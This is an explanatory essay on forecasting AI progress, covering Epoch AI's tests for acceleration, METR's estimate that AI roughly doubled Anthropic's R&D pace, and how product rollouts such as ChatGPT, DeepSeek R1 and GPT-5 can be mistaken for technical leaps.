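Hacking and mathematics are single fields, and one field can improve suddenly while AI as a whole stays on its trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four broader measures. The first two were the Epoch Capabilities Index and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics tests, including FrontierMath, and the fourth from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. On all four, steady progress appears as a straight line over time and acceleration as an upward curve.

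### Eight curves and four measures

The study, from April 2026, fitted eight curves to each measure. Here y is the score, t is the time in years, and the other letters are numbers that the fit chooses:

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and all others | Constant for each kind, with a possible jump between them |
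| Joined lines | One line, or two that meet at a date the fit chooses | Constant, with at most one change |
| Logarithmic | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b × e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage every year |
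| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on a definite date |

A more flexible curve will usually fit known data better, even if it is useless for forecasting. Epoch AI therefore judged the curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, a method called cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the scores up to a cutoff date, measured its errors on models from the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated. For the ECI, the first cutoff was June 2024.

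Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, so the study also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a record, and another used the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best available score day by day. All four versions led to the same main conclusions.

Progress accelerated on three of the measures (the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index), compared with a single line from 2023 onwards. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted these three best. Reasoning models started with a one-off rise and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted its scores best.

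The reasoning split benefits from hindsight, which cross-validation can't remove. A forecaster in June 2024 wouldn't have known to draw a second line, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September. Several other upward-bending curves also predicted well, but their forecasts of future progress differ. Under the reasoning split, progress continues at its new, steady pace, while under the hyperbola it keeps accelerating until the formula breaks down. The study is therefore strong evidence that progress accelerated, but it is only weak evidence about which curve progress follows.

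Later data from Epoch AI help separate the one-off rise from the change in slope. Since September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the previous record of 130. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken about 13 months, so o1-mini was roughly ten months early. Given the uncertainty in its score, it could have been anywhere from three to thirteen months early. Over the next two years, the steeper slope added about 16 points beyond the old trend, three times as much as the initial jump.

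### Which change made the difference?

"Reasoning model" is shorthand for three changes that developers made within a few months. They used more reinforcement learning in post-training, their models began writing out long chains of reasoning, and each answer took more inference compute. Most models in the record have either all of these changes or none. If the changes together added 6 points, the data would fit equally well whether reinforcement learning added all 6 or each change added 2.

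Controlled experiments could better separate the effects of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A developer could give a model the same reinforcement learning but limit it to short answers, or give a model without that training the same number of tokens to think with. Even then, the gains might not divide neatly. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning, and a longer chain uses more compute, so each change helps more when combined with the others.

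The timing of the speedup also doesn't clearly match the arrival of reasoning models. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the ECI's growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The six-month gap could easily come from having too few models, but it could also mean that something else had started to speed up progress first.

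WeirdML showed no clear acceleration, which suggests that the acceleration on the other three measures may not have been general. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. The other measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. This difference is what we would expect if reinforcement learning had sped up progress in the abilities developers trained for, while others kept improving at the old rate. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected.

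### The forecast of a plateau

The same history can support a forecast of slower progress. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that recent growth came from two technologies, base models and reasoning, each of which follows an S-curve: it grows slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. They multiply the two together, because reasoning makes a strong base model more useful and can't work without one. In simplified form,

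time horizon = k × base × (1 + m × reasoning)

where k and m are constants, and base and reasoning each run from 0 to 1. In this invented example, k is 10 minutes and m is 9:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models (share of their limit) | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Reasoning (share of its limit) | 0% | 0% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 100% |
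| Time horizon (minutes) | 1 | 5 | 13 | 54 | 95 | 100 |

For the first four years, the horizon grows by a factor of 2.5 to 4.5 each year, which a forecaster could reasonably call exponential growth. But the gains from base models are almost exhausted by year 4, and progress stops when the gains from reasoning are exhausted too. Restarting it would take another breakthrough.

Ge and colleagues fitted their model to 15 leading systems, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They estimated that base models had passed the midpoint of their S-curve in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Their forecast and METR's exponential one were nearly the same until about July 2026, so the data available in February couldn't have shown which was more accurate.

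Ge and colleagues also fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons, with a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential. That comparison favours the S-curve, because they fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. They acknowledged this and presented their work as a plausible alternative rather than a firm forecast.

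The single curve had its midpoint in June 2025, so its ceiling was twice the horizon at that date. METR measured horizons of 94 and 138 minutes for the models released before and after it, which puts the ceiling between three and five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four days before the paper, had a horizon of about twelve hours.

The two-part model lasted longer. The best ECI score was 162.5 in June 2026, and no model released in July beat it, which would have looked like the start of a plateau. But according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when it was released on 9 November, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score.

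This fits the forecast badly, as a rough conversion shows. If reasoning was halfway to its limit in June and base models were close to theirs, the time horizon could at most double after that. A doubling corresponded to about five ECI points when the index launched, so ECI scores should have reached a maximum of around 168. The November record is six points higher. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds results, which can move a score by a point or so, and the ECI doesn't track the horizon perfectly. Still, progress after June was about twice as fast as the 14-point trend, whereas the model predicted a slowdown.

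Progress in reasoning might still follow an S-curve with a later midpoint and a higher ceiling. Forecasters can rarely locate the midpoint while growth is still fast, because the early part of every S-curve looks exponential. Tests hard enough to measure progress are also running out. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

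The November record also departs from the steady trend since 2024. A straight line through the record-setting scores from o1-mini to June's Claude Fable 5 predicts about 168 for 9 November, and Fable 5.2's score came around five months earlier than that line predicts. Two companies reached that level within days of each other, so the jump probably wasn't due to one developer's lucky training run. Too little time has passed to tell whether it is a one-time jump or a second acceleration.

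### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Explaining sudden-looking progress as the product of gradual inputs assumes that the inputs do grow gradually. That assumption becomes doubtful if AI does a growing share of AI research, because each better model then speeds up the work on its successor.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of whether this is happening. Over eleven weeks, METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free tokens.

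Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

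Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Public scores allow a crude check. This table takes the ECI scores of each company's best models at the start and end of two periods and divides the gain by the time between them:

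| | Earlier period | Points a year | Recent period | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | 12.9 | September 2025 to November 2026 | 24.3 | 1.9 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to October 2025 | 12.8 | October 2025 to November 2026 | about 21 | 1.7 |

Anthropic's ratio matches METR's estimate, but the result depends heavily on the November records. If the recent period ends in July instead, the ratios are 1.5 for Anthropic and 1.2 for OpenAI.

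Mythos Preview's leap in April could make a one-off rise look like a steeper slope, so data from unreleased models help distinguish the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) He argues that the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule this out. Those scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

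### Was AI the cause?

METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Public scores give the 1.9 some support, so it deserves more confidence than the 80%.

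*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If each company sped up only once, large-scale reinforcement learning could have caused both accelerations, with Anthropic benefiting a year later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI systems doing research, because coding agents weren't good enough in 2024.

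This is a serious objection to treating Anthropic's trend as evidence of a feedback loop, but the November scores weaken it. OpenAI already had reasoning models by late 2024, so the late arrival of such models can't explain a second acceleration at OpenAI. If OpenAI's ratio of 1.7 holds over the next few releases, something newer is speeding up both companies.

Compute for experiments is another candidate. METR ruled out training compute, which goes into the finished models, but researchers also need compute to try out ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

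software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Doubling software progress through labour alone takes about 3.5 times as much labour (2^(1/0.55)). If the company also doubles its R&D compute, it needs only twice the labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy them more compute, and that accounting for that extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

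How to divide the credit depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also contributed indirectly to the gains from that compute. The division still matters for forecasting because compute requires money and chips, so growth that depends on it may be easier to foresee and harder to sustain.

Anthropic's public statements had suggested a slower pace. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. On 10 November,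 Anthropic said in an amended share-offering filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. A gradual change inside the company would have looked sudden to someone who had relied on the August statement.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than doubling what researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

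Cotra first argues that AI labour speeds up only part of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the whole speedup has to come from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability gained 0.55 units a year, of which algorithms contributed 0.297. If the total doubles to 1.10 and compute still adds about 0.25, algorithms must contribute about 0.85, nearly three times as much as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because AI's role is uncertain.

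The second step is that better algorithms come from experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute keeps growing as before, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour (the square of the speedup).

Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Before AI helped much, companies offset this by hiring people and buying compute at a fairly steady rate. Sustaining a faster pace requires labour to grow faster too, so Cotra suggests that the speed-up needed today, after months of accelerated progress, may be about tenfold. She compares this to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, which is more useful than a team of ten because the team has to coordinate.

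The conclusion is very sensitive to the starting estimate. Applying her first two steps to the figures of Ho and colleagues gives:

| Overall pace compared with before | 1.3× | 1.4× | 2× | 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required pace of algorithmic progress | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.9× | 4.7× |
| Required research labour | 2.5× | 3.1× | 8.2× | 22× |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up therefore implies a range of 2.5 to 22 for labour. These figures hold only if AI caused the whole acceleration, and any extra R&D compute would lower them.

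Anthropic's staff informally report that they work about twelve times faster, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to her own estimate. Anthropic's records of merged code are somewhat better evidence. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Code is only part of research, so an eightfold rise in code could accompany a much smaller rise in discoveries.

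### What other companies report

OpenAI's measurements suggest a more modest effect. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that when OpenAI's agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, to 79% for monitoring training runs.

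Suppose the work that agents complete successfully takes no human time, and people do everything else at their old speed. If agents complete 46% of the work, the remaining 54% takes 54% of the time, so researchers get 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as much done. Under Cotra's first two steps, that would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth. The calculation leaves out the time people spend checking the agents' work. It also omits experiments that nobody would have had time to run without agents, which could be the larger benefit. OpenAI's median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, far more than it would take to replace a few hours of routine work.

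Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Writing code faster will hardly help if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments or deciding which ones to run, which would explain the lack of a speed-up.

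The company's AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a month later, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The situation may have changed by the time of the interview, or he may have meant a broader kind of help than the October report measured. The October figures are more specific, so they are better evidence for the period they cover.

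The technologist Ramez Naam objects that benchmarks overstate AI's ability to do real work. Much real work lacks the clear instructions and definite way to check the answer that benchmark tasks have. METR limits its estimate to well-specified tasks for a similar reason, and Lorica says it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work.

Naam's objection affects the level of ability more than its trend, because benchmarks that overstated ability by the same amount every year would still show the right rate of progress. They would exaggerate the acceleration only if the overstatement were growing, for instance because developers train more and more on tasks that resemble the tests. WeirdML's steady trend up to April is a reason to take that possibility seriously. But a feedback loop doesn't require AI to be good at every kind of work, because much AI research consists of making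 a program run faster or reducing a measured loss, and a computer can check both.

### A loop without a jump

Combined figures for companies can also be misleading, because the overall growth rate can rise just from the faster-growing company making up more of the total, even if neither company's growth speeds up. Todd gives the example of revenue. OpenAI's had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the combined rate rose towards tenfold as Anthropic's share increased. In a feedback loop, by contrast, each company's own growth rate rises because its models help to build their successors.

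Such a loop can be perfectly continuous. Suppose capability starts out rising by 14 points a year and every five points speed up research by 10%. At the same time, every five points use up some of the easier ideas and make the next improvement harder to find. The outcome depends on how much harder:

| Points gained after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas get no harder | 16 | 40 | 85 |
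| Ideas get 10% harder | 14 | 28 | 42 |
| Ideas get 15% harder | 13 | 25 | 36 |

No row contains a jump. In the first row, the pace rises gradually from 14 points a year to 19 by the end of the first year. At that point, a forecaster who had expected steady progress would be only two points too low. That error would be hard to notice, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for a leading model like GPT-5.5 Pro is about 159 to 165. After three years, the forecast would be 43 points too low, or about three years of progress at the original pace. The curve in the first row becomes infinite after three years and nine months, but a shortage of chips, data or money would presumably slow progress before then.

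In the second row, a loop exists but doesn't speed up progress. AI makes researchers faster, but each improvement takes correspondingly more work, so the trend stays straight. In the third row, progress slows even though AI helps more every year. So AI could have contributed to DeepMind's research even though DeepMind's index is steady, and a growing contribution from AI doesn't by itself imply runaway progress.

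A forecaster who tracked only chips and staff would miss the difference between these cases. Both inputs could grow at the usual rate while the forecast failed, because neither count includes AI labour, which could make the amount of research done per employee rise faster and faster.

Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, within a year. That extrapolation assumes the feedback loop speeds up research more than its growing difficulty slows it down. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Forecasters outside Anthropic can watch whether the 2026 pace continues on new tests, especially ones like WeirdML that developers haven't trained for.

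## When is a sudden impact only a rollout, and how can a forecaster tell?

In June 2022, Google reported that its language model Minerva had solved about half the problems in MATH, a test of high-school competition questions. Forecasters had expected the best system to solve about one in eight. Google never turned Minerva into a public product, and few people outside the field heard of it. Five months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat interface to a version of a model it had finished training at the start of the year, and drew wide public attention to AI. Someone who judged progress by public reaction would have missed Minerva and thought ChatGPT was the breakthrough.

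A rollout spreads an existing capability to more users through a release, a lower price, an easier interface or more spending. It can affect people as much as a technical advance does, but it is a poor guide to how fast the technology is improving.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had fine-tuned the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). People ranked alternative answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI then trained the chatbot to give answers that the second model scored highly. OpenAI had already used these methods for InstructGPT, a model it offered to developers from January 2022. For ChatGPT, it changed only some details of how it collected the data.

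Anyone who opened a developer account could therefore have used something similar for most of 2022. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who worked on it. One of them, Jan Leike, said that "it's not a fundamentally more capable model than what we had previously". Another, John Schulman, said the models didn't differ substantially on standard benchmarks, but ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. Google also had a conversational model, LaMDA, but had let only a limited group of people try it.

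OpenAI expected little from ChatGPT. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that early testers weren't sure what to talk to the chatbot about. The company tried building expert chatbots for particular professions, found it lacked the data, and released the general one almost as a last resort. Some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to reporting quoted by Willison (2023). A million people used it within five days, and about 100 million were using it each month by early 2023.

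These employees probably knew more about the model's abilities than anyone else, yet even their most optimistic estimate was too low by a factor of ten. Knowing what a system can do evidently doesn't help much in predicting how many people will use it.

Several things changed when ChatGPT launched. Before then, a newcomer needed a developer account, had to pay for each token after a free trial, and had to know how to phrase a prompt. ChatGPT was free and worked like a messaging app. Suppose a launch makes five times as many people hear of a system, makes each of them five times as likely to try it, and makes each person who tries it five times as likely to get something useful. The number of people who get something useful then rises 125-fold (5 × 5 × 5), even if the underlying model is the same.

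Word of mouth can add a threshold like the one in a nuclear reactor. If each user's screenshots attract 0.8 new users on average, 1,000 early users lead to only 5,000 in total. If they attract 1.2, the number keeps growing until the product runs out of new people to reach. Making the answers somewhat more fun to share could therefore turn a minor product into a huge one. Schulman remembers his Twitter feed filling up with ChatGPT screenshots, which fits this explanation, but Leike admitted that OpenAI didn't know what had made the chatbot spread.

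ChatGPT did involve technical changes. Liam Fedus, another of the people Heaven interviewed, said the added conversational data had "a big positive impact", and Leike described the chatbot's greater helpfulness as "amazing progress". Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* that later GPT models were more capable and also changed what a deployable AI system is. ChatGPT made it much easier for ordinary people to get good results from a model, but only slightly improved the results an expert could get.

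### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. A week later, Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its stock-market value in a day. The loss of nearly $600 billion was the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Many investors apparently concluded that AI would now need far fewer chips.

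Most of the information behind this fear was about a month old. In late December, DeepSeek had released V3, the base model for R1, and reported that V3's final training run had cost about $5.6 million. The most visible change in the days before the crash was the DeepSeek app's rise to the top of Apple's US download chart.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3's cost was on an existing trend. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls about fourfold a year. V3 was competing with American models from roughly a year earlier, and he judged it to be about a factor of two behind them in effective compute. A model on the trend would therefore have been eight times cheaper than they were (4 × 2). Amodei said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If that means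 $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper, which is slightly behind the trend. If Sonnet cost $45 million, V3 was on trend.

Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, because he ran a competitor and was using the essay to argue for stricter controls on chip sales to China. But his fourfold rate lies between the estimates given earlier for algorithmic progress, about 2.8-fold and sixfold a year. Even at the slowest of these rates, V3 was only about as cheap as one would expect.

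R1's price is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, about 1/27 of what OpenAI charged for o1. Stewart (2026) reports in the October *Epoch Brief* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over three years. At that rate, a 27-fold fall would take about 15 months. R1 arrived four months after the first version of o1, so it looked about eleven months early.

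Part of that lead probably came from OpenAI's profit margin, since o1 had almost no competition at first. Eleven days after R1, OpenAI released o3-mini, which did about as well as o1 on many technical tests and cost $4.40 per million tokens. OpenAI had announced that model in December, so cheaper reasoning was already coming. R1 brought the fall in price forward, and it showed that a Chinese company could compete near the frontier. Those were good reasons to revise a forecast of OpenAI's profits, but they didn't justify a steeper trend line for the cost of training.

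### GPT-5

By contrast, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people were disappointed, and some took it as evidence that progress had stalled. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* responds to Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who had dismissed the idea that human-level AI was imminent, and objects that the only reason anyone had heard him give was "GPT-5".

How much GPT-5 improved depends on the model one compares it with. These are METR's time horizons on its original tasks:

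| Earlier model | Its time horizon (minutes) | GPT-5's (minutes) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, released April 2025 | 94 | 138 | 1.5-fold |
| GPT-4o, released May 2024 | 9.2 | 138 | 15-fold |

The 15-fold rise took about 15 months, or one doubling every 115 days. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4o and GPT-5, the launch would have looked like an enormous leap. Because it had released o1, o3 and several other models in between, only about a seventh of the progress (measured in doublings) came with GPT-5 itself. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5* how shocking o3's results had been the previous December. By August, people had got used to reasoning models.

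Some free users of ChatGPT did see a sudden change, because GPT-4o was their standard model until the day GPT-5 replaced it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that fewer than 1% of free users had been using reasoning models on a given day, and that this rose to 7% after the launch. Wildeford's subtitle calls GPT-5 "a small step for intelligence, a giant leap for normal people". But the table exaggerates the change for these users, because METR tested GPT-5 with long reasoning and most free users still got quick answers without it.

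GPT-5 may also have been less capable than the best model OpenAI could build. One reader of a review of the launch suggested that the company wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model it could, because small models are cheap to run. Less than three weeks before the launch, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

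### Capability overhang and diffusion

A capability overhang is the gap between what existing systems can do and what people use them for. When a new product or tool closes part of that gap, use can rise much faster than ability does.

An overhang lets use grow quickly only until it reaches what the system can already do. Suppose an AI system could do 20% of a company's work but does only 2%, and a better interface raises this sixfold to 12% within a year. Another sixfold increase would bring it to 72%, but the same system can't go beyond 20%. After that, use can grow only as fast as the AI's ability and the company's willingness to rely on it.

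Claude Mythos Preview may have drawn attention to an overhang in hacking. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, suggests that people had been "sleeping on AI and cyber" and that the model's release made them notice abilities that were already developing. He cites security fixes in the Firefox browser, which averaged about 25 a month in 2025. The monthly number rose to about 65 in February and March, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a new scaffold were being used to search for flaws, and reached 423 in April with Mythos Preview. The rise to 65 came before anyone outside a small circle knew of Mythos Preview. The rise to 423 can't all be due to the new model, because spending on such searches surged too.

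Comparing two models' attacks on the same software gives clearer evidence of a technical advance. Wiblin reports that Opus 4.6 produced two fully working exploits for a version of Firefox, and Mythos Preview produced 181 for the same version. A larger audience can't explain that difference.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor built a broader argument on the distinction between ability and use. They separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, individuals' decisions to use them, and diffusion, in which whole industries and institutions reorganise around the technology. Invention can be fast while diffusion takes decades. Factory owners, for example, got little benefit from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and ways of working, which took about forty years.

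Their evidence on AI includes a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. A count of users can therefore make a technology seem far more embedded in the economy than it is.

This argument holds best for slow-moving organisations such as hospitals and courts. It holds less well for programming, where tests make an agent worth using before it is reliable and many people changed how they work within a few months. It also depends on AI systems remaining tools people have to learn to use. An agent that could do a whole job without supervision would require less reorganisation, though somebody would still have to decide to trust it.

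Sarma and colleagues distinguish between AI capability, deployment and the transformation of society, and they cite a large survey of AI researchers to show how much forecasts of each can differ. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, it was 2116. The 69-year gap seems too large to reflect careful reasoning about adoption, and rewording a question could move the answers by 10 to 15 years. But the survey does show that someone who asks "when will AI do our jobs?" may get a date for when machines will be able to do them or for when employers will have adopted the machines.

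Publicity can also create an event when there is little new ability or use. In January 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous when more than a million agents appeared to be talking to one another. Security researchers soon found that people had directed most of the activity.

### What each mistake does to a forecast

Taking a rollout for a technical advance puts a break in the trend where there was none. Release dates alone can do this. If two models finish training T months apart and their developer holds them back for d₁ and d₂ months, the gap between their releases is

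T + d₂ − d₁

When the delay between training and release is the same for each model, release dates give the right pace of progress. When the delay shrinks, progress looks faster than it was. The general public first used GPT-3.5 through ChatGPT, about ten months after it had finished training. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, having finished it the previous summer, according to Altman. The two models were finished roughly half a year apart but reached the public three and a half months apart. Someone who started following AI in November 2022 and judged by release dates would have overestimated the pace by a factor of nearly two.

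The damage grows when a forecaster extends the false slope. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the analysis of Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's index, contains a good illustration. Its author converted the jump in score into a time horizon of 87 hours, up from about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 two months before. The horizon had been doubling every three months. The author then asked what would happen if it doubled every month from then on, and stressed that this was unlikely. Here is that calculation next to two more cautious readings of the same evidence:

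| Reading of the jump | Horizon in April | Doubling time afterwards | Horizon seven months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 19 hours | 3 months | 96 hours (2.4 working weeks) |
| Level shift | 87 hours | 3 months | 438 hours (11 working weeks) |
| Acceleration | 87 hours | 1 month | 11,136 hours (5.3 working years) |

A forecaster who misjudges only the one-off rise will be off by a factor of about five, but one who also misjudges the slope will be off by a factor of more than a hundred, and that error keeps growing. Later scores suggest that monthly doubling was much too fast. Between June and November, the record on the public Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 11.5 points. At the usual conversion of five points per doubling, that is about 2.3 doublings, whereas monthly doubling would have produced five.

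The opposite mistake, taking a technical advance for a rollout, delays the response. Suppose a bank needs a year to replace its vulnerable software and plans to finish just before attackers reach a certain level of skill. A new model then reaches that level seven months early. If the bank dismisses the news as marketing and keeps its schedule, its systems will be exposed for seven months. If it responds at once, it may be able to shorten that period by spending more.

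When deciding how to respond to a sudden impact, it often doesn't matter whether AI capabilities jumped. Wiblin argues that how society should respond to AI hacking depends on how capable the systems are and where the trend is heading, regardless of how much Mythos Preview contributed. An attacker who uses a two-year-old ability for the first time is just as dangerous as one who uses a new ability. Distinguishing a rollout from a technical advance matters most for predicting what will come next.

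Wiblin regrets having described Mythos Preview in April as an AI that could break into "almost any computer on Earth". Anthropic's evidence showed that the model could find serious flaws in major browsers and operating systems, but not that it could combine enough of them to take over any given machine.

### The forecasting record

The best-documented forecasts of AI progress come from contests with money or reputations at stake. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on two benchmarks for June 2022. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the results:

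| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |

The best score on MATH at the time of the forecast was about 7%, and many of the forecasters considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Measured in log odds, the scale used earlier for o3, the actual gain was almost four times the predicted gain.

The MATH result came from Minerva, which Google made by training its largest language model further on mathematical text. Google prompted Minerva to reason step by step, had it answer each question many times, and took the most common answer. With one attempt per question, Minerva scored about 34%, so extra inference compute explains some of the surprise but far from all of it. Google published the result on the last day of the forecasting period. If it had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked considerably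 better, which is a reason not to read too much into any single deadline.

Steinhardt's next contest covered the year to June 2023. The forecasters' predictions were again too low, but Steinhardt's own did well. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score, 86.4%, was at the 66th. He had evidently learned from the previous year how fast the scores could rise.

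In a mid-2022 survey by AI Impacts, researchers predicted that it would take years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. According to Grey and Segerie, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did these things within months. But GPT-3.5 had finished training before the survey began. Some of the researchers may therefore also have misjudged what AI could already do, because few of them had tested the best models.

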